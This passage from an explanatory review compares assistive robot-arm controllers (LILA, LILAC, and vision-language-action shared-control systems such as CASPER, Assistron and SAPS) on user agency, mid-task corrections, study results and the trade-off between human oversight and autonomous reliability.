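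Intended users who already have a robot arm on their wheelchair may have years of practice with mode switching, and neither study included any such users. LILA's advantage for beginners could shrink for them, or it could grow on harder tasks that require moving in several directions at once.

LILA also lacks precision on harder tasks. When Cui and colleagues retrained it for desk tasks, people could steer the gripper to a drawer but got stuck trying to line it up with the small knob. LILA accepts one instruction at the start, and the resulting controls didn't allow movements precise enough to finish the grasp.

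## Can the user correct the robot midway, and who is in control?

In the LILA paper, Karamcheti and colleagues write that "humans retain agency" with this kind of controller because the user is responsible for the robot's motion. If the arm does something unsafe or unwanted, the user can stop giving input, then reset the arm, give a new instruction or switch to a more complex control mode. LILA matches every request, even an unfamiliar one, to a task it was trained on. The researchers defend this by arguing that a user who sees the arm heading for the wrong object can always stop it.

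Being able to stop an assistive arm is valuable when it works close to someone's face. To complete a task, the user also needs the right movement to be available.

### When the needed movement is missing

At each moment, LILA's decoder gives the user a two-dimensional set of movements for an arm with seven joints. The user can choose any movement in that set, but can influence the set itself only through the instruction they gave at the start. If the gripper has to tilt to line up with a drawer knob and neither joystick axis tilts it, the user can stop the arm but can't open the drawer. The set changes as the arm moves, so the user may be able to reach the right pose indirectly, but only by trial and error. Switching to end-effector control would solve the problem, but in the LILA study that was a competing method that LILA's users couldn't switch to.

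The Alberta group found that an autoencoder of this kind can move the arm while nobody is touching the joystick, so even stopping the arm requires a safeguard.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied whether users feel in control. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide a seven-DoF arm to objects on a table. The software blended the direction of the person's push with the straight-line direction to the object, and the robot's share ranged from 0 to 100%. As with LILA, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, but at 100% the person controlled only when and how fast it moved. Larger robot shares improved performance, measured by the length of the arm's path, but weakened people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens.

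So people can feel less in control even when the arm never moves without their input. The result may not apply fully to LILA, where no separate robot command competes with the user's. Collier and colleagues draw on a theory that people's sense of agency weakens when an action's outcome differs from what they expected. On that theory, how much control LILA's users feel would depend heavily on how predictable its controls are. The survey items that the LILA and LILAC papers discuss cover helpfulness, ease of use, smoothness and willingness to use the method again, but none directly measures whether participants felt in control.

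### Adding corrections

Many participants in the LILA study instinctively corrected the robot aloud, with phrases such as "a little to the right", but LILA could not use these corrections. LILAC (Language-Informed Latent Actions with Corrections) lets the user give a correction at any time, and the correction changes what the joystick does.

Cui and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the robot to put a book on a shelf. The user steers the book to the shelf, but it is at the wrong angle and the joystick can't straighten it. After the user says "tilt down a little bit", pushing the joystick left tilts the gripper. Once the book is level, the user presses a button to return to the controls for shelving it.

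The system stores corrections in a stack. Each new correction goes on top, and the button removes the top one. Only the most recent utterance affects the controls, so the system can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way", which depend on what the user said before.

LILAC's controls are also easier to analyze than LILA's. The network outputs a matrix $B$ with six rows and two columns, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the robot computes its movement as

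$$a = Bz = z_1 b_1 + z_2 b_2.$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the joystick readings. The action $a$ has six numbers, for forward, sideways and upward movement of the hand and for roll, pitch and yaw. In an invented example, the shelving instruction might give

$$b_1 = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad b_2 = (0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

A push of $z = (0.5, 0.2)$ then produces $a = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0)$. The hand moves forward, sideways and up at once, which would require two modes in ordinary end-effector control. But the fifth number, pitch, is zero in both columns, so no push can tilt the book. The correction "tilt down" replaces $b_1$ with something like $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$, so a push along the first joystick axis now changes only the pitch.

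Because $a = Bz$, a centered joystick always produces zero movement, and pushing it the opposite way reverses the movement from any given position. LILA had to learn reversal from demonstrations that went back and forth. LILAC also makes the two columns of $B$ perpendicular and of length one, so the two joystick axes never duplicate each other.

### Why one example of a correction can be enough

An instruction such as "pick up the book" means different movements depending on where the arm and the book are. "Tilt down" means the same thing everywhere. LILAC uses this difference through a gate, a number $\alpha$ that determines whether the network takes the state into account:

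$$h_{\text{gated}} = \alpha\, h_{\text{state}} + (1 - \alpha)\, k.$$

The list $h_{\text{state}}$ summarizes the arm's pose and the objects' positions, while $k$ is a learned list that is the same in every situation. The network receives the full state when $\alpha = 1$, as for "pick up the book", and only $k$ when $\alpha = 0$, as for "tilt down". The wording of the utterance then modifies the resulting list through FiLM, as in LILA.

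Without the gate, the researchers would have to demonstrate "to the left" from several positions to teach the network that position doesn't matter. With $\alpha = 0$, the position can't affect the output, so $B$ is the same everywhere and one example is enough. This works because LILAC's actions describe hand movements, whereas LILA's actions are joint speeds, and moving the hand left takes different joint speeds in different poses.

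The large language model GPT-3 sets $\alpha$ from the words alone. The simpler method of counting the objects named in a sentence would fail for "no, the blue!", which refers to an object without naming it. Cui and colleagues allowed themselves at most ten minutes to write the prompt and tested it on five sentences.

### Did corrections help?

In the 2022 pilot study with five people, end-effector control nearly matched LILAC. The study used only a handful of corrections, covering six basic directions plus "lower the bowl" and "tilt the cup". The survey results for the two methods were mixed. Joystick input was much jerkier with end-effector control, but LILAC took longer to get used to.

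Karamcheti and colleagues expected end-effector control to do worse on harder tasks such as wiping or feeding, which require moving in three or more directions at once. That is plausible, but LILAC's user can also control only two axes at a time. In the 2023 paper, Cui and colleagues say that simple corrections may not be enough for such tasks.

The 2023 study had 12 university students, four of whom had operated a robot before. Each did three of five desk tasks, with two attempts per task and method:

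- throw a crumpled piece of paper into a bin
- move a marker from a shelf to a tin
- open a drawer by its small knob
- slide a book into a shelf with a few millimeters to spare
- water a plant, with marbles standing in for water

The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of full tasks, then spent under two hours recording corrections by replaying the demonstrations and interrupting them at random points.

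LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its advantage over both LILA and imitation learning was statistically significant for grasping the object, transferring it and completing the task, but not for reaching it. Participants also rated LILAC significantly higher on six of seven survey items. At the drawer knob, where LILA's users got stuck, LILAC's users could correct the gripper's position and continue. The imitation learner knocked over the cup in the watering task, and by then a correction would have been too late.

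This is good evidence that letting users correct the robot makes LILA more useful. It is weaker evidence that the gate helps, because the LILA baseline had neither the gate nor corrections. Testing a version that accepted corrections without a gate would separate the two effects.

The more serious gap is that the study left out end-effector control, which had come close to LILAC in the pilot. Cui and colleagues noticed that some participants soon abandoned the controls for the main instruction and did most of the task in correction mode, moving along one axis at a time. The researchers call this "a glorified end-effector control". For those participants, LILAC was close to mode switching by voice, and the study can't show whether it was any better than mode switching by button.

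LILAC still gives users more control than LILA. If the training data include corrections for every direction and rotation, the user can eventually reach almost any pose by naming one movement after another. But this loses the main advantage of latent actions, that one push can combine several movements. Words can also be ambiguous, because some participants meant "rotate" from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

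### Large models that move the arm themselves

The main argument for small learned controllers was that they need few demonstrations. Large pretrained models weaken this argument because they learn a lot about objects and tasks before anyone records a demonstration in the user's home. They also change what happens when the user lets go of the joystick.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of task to the user. The user begins steering a two-armed mobile robot, and GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, makes several parallel guesses about their goal from camera images. When enough of the guesses agree, the robot announces the goal and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. If they accept, the robot carries out one of eight prepared skills, such as picking up or pouring, and then returns control. The user's steering doesn't affect the movement while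 the skill runs.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper for three tasks, including fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container of their choice. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, compared with 76.4% when they steered the robot throughout, and took an average of 218.5 seconds instead of 256. They also preferred Casper on all ten items of a satisfaction survey that Liu and colleagues adapted from LILAC's. But one participant complained that the robot sometimes failed partway, which "led to a state where it was harder to control the robot".

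*Assistron* has a vision-language-action model move the arm towards whatever the user has asked for. When the model is about to grasp or release something, the system holds the gripper and prompts the user to take over. The user can also intervene at any other time by moving the joystick. Their input then guides the model's choice of movement without fully replacing it, according to

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a).$$

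Here $p(a)$ is how likely a movement $a$ is under the model, and $p(u \mid a)$ is how well that movement fits the joystick command $u$. The resulting movement is reasonably likely under both. The two can conflict when the person wants a movement that is very unlikely under the model, and the researchers suggest that future versions should then fall back on pure joystick control. LILA's users face a similar problem when they need a movement that the decoder can't produce.

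Seventeen able-bodied beginners used the shared-control system to tidy a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the steps, compared with 96.3% using only the joystick. The model on its own completed 13.7%. Shared control was slightly slower than the joystick, at 324.5 seconds against 305.9, yet people rated it as quicker, easier and less work. They rated it lower on trust and on an item labeled "Wanted". The researchers interpret these lower ratings as a sign that people felt a loss of direct agency.

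SAPS also lets a vision-language-action model act whenever the person gives no input. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what happens when the person does steer. Fourteen able-bodied people took part, and 13 of them used the real arm.

- Takeover: the person's command replaces the model's. The success rate on the real arm was 77.4%.
- Equal blend: the robot averages the two commands. The success rate was 64.3%.
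- Agreement: the model's share is $w = 1/(1 + e^{-6\cos\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two commands. The success rate was 67.2%.

Under the agreement rule, the model has almost full control when the person's and the model's commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposed. This lets the person reverse a mistake. With an equal blend, pushing back equally hard only cancels the model's command, and the arm stays where it is. One simulated task required people to push steadily against the model, which is probably why the equal blend did not reduce their workload in simulation.

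On the real arm, none of the 13 participants ranked steering without the model first, but the man with quadriplegia who tested the system at home did. He is 40, has lived with a spinal cord injury for 20 years and gave himself the highest score for experience with robots. With the real arm, he succeeded equally often with and without the model, and he was 15.5% faster with the model. But he rated the workload at 27.5 out of 100 for steering alone and at 36.7 to 44.2 for the three shared methods. He had no training with shared control and did not know which method was active, so his view might change with practice. Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy, although autonomy took much less effort.

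*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026), which cites both LILA and LILAC, describes a system in which the user starts a movement and the model finishes it. The model builds each short movement from a sequence of codes, and the first few set its overall direction. When the user presses a direction key, the system fills in those codes and the model generates the rest. In one test, replacing a single code sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, while replacing two did so in every trial.

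Seven people then used the method to put a banana in a drawer and close it, and their input raised the success rate from 10% to 72.5%. For swapping two sponges, the average share of steps completed rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. These results show that human input helps the model, but Chan and Kao did not test people steering without the model, so the study does not show whether it helps the person.

Given these four studies, it is hard to recommend training a new small controller for each household, at least where a suitable large model can run. The user is still needed, because in the SAPS and Assistron tests a model from 2025 seldom succeeded without help, though newer models may do better. None of the four studies included LILA or LILAC, so there is no direct comparison. LILAC has only 188,000 parameters and can train on a laptop. Its arm also stays still when the user lets go, whereas with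 SAPS or Assistron letting go returns control to the model, and the user has to do something else to stop the arm.

### A person in the room

Karamcheti still wants people to be part of the system. Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together* quotes him in August 2026 saying researchers should design models around "the idea that there's going to be a person in the room". In his view, robots don't have to be perfect if they can ask for help and learn from the person who gives it. He thinks they could go into use at 95% reliability and improve from there. He argues that getting from 95% to 99% takes far more data than getting from 90% to 95%.

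The studies above give him some support, since people and models together did much better than the models alone. Planning for human help also makes sense when failures are easy to notice and fix, such as when a gripper misses a drawer knob.

Karamcheti contrasts his approach with that of the many researchers and companies who want robots reliable enough to work without human oversight. They have a strong case too. If a chore has ten steps and the robot has an independent 95% chance of success at each one, it finishes the chore only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Some mistakes, such as spilling a hot drink on someone, also happen too fast for anyone to intervene.

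Reliability matters especially for the people this research is meant to help. A user with limited arm movement may be able to steer the robot away from a mistake but unable to pick up a cup it has dropped. If a caregiver has to stay nearby in case that happens, the user has not gained much independence.
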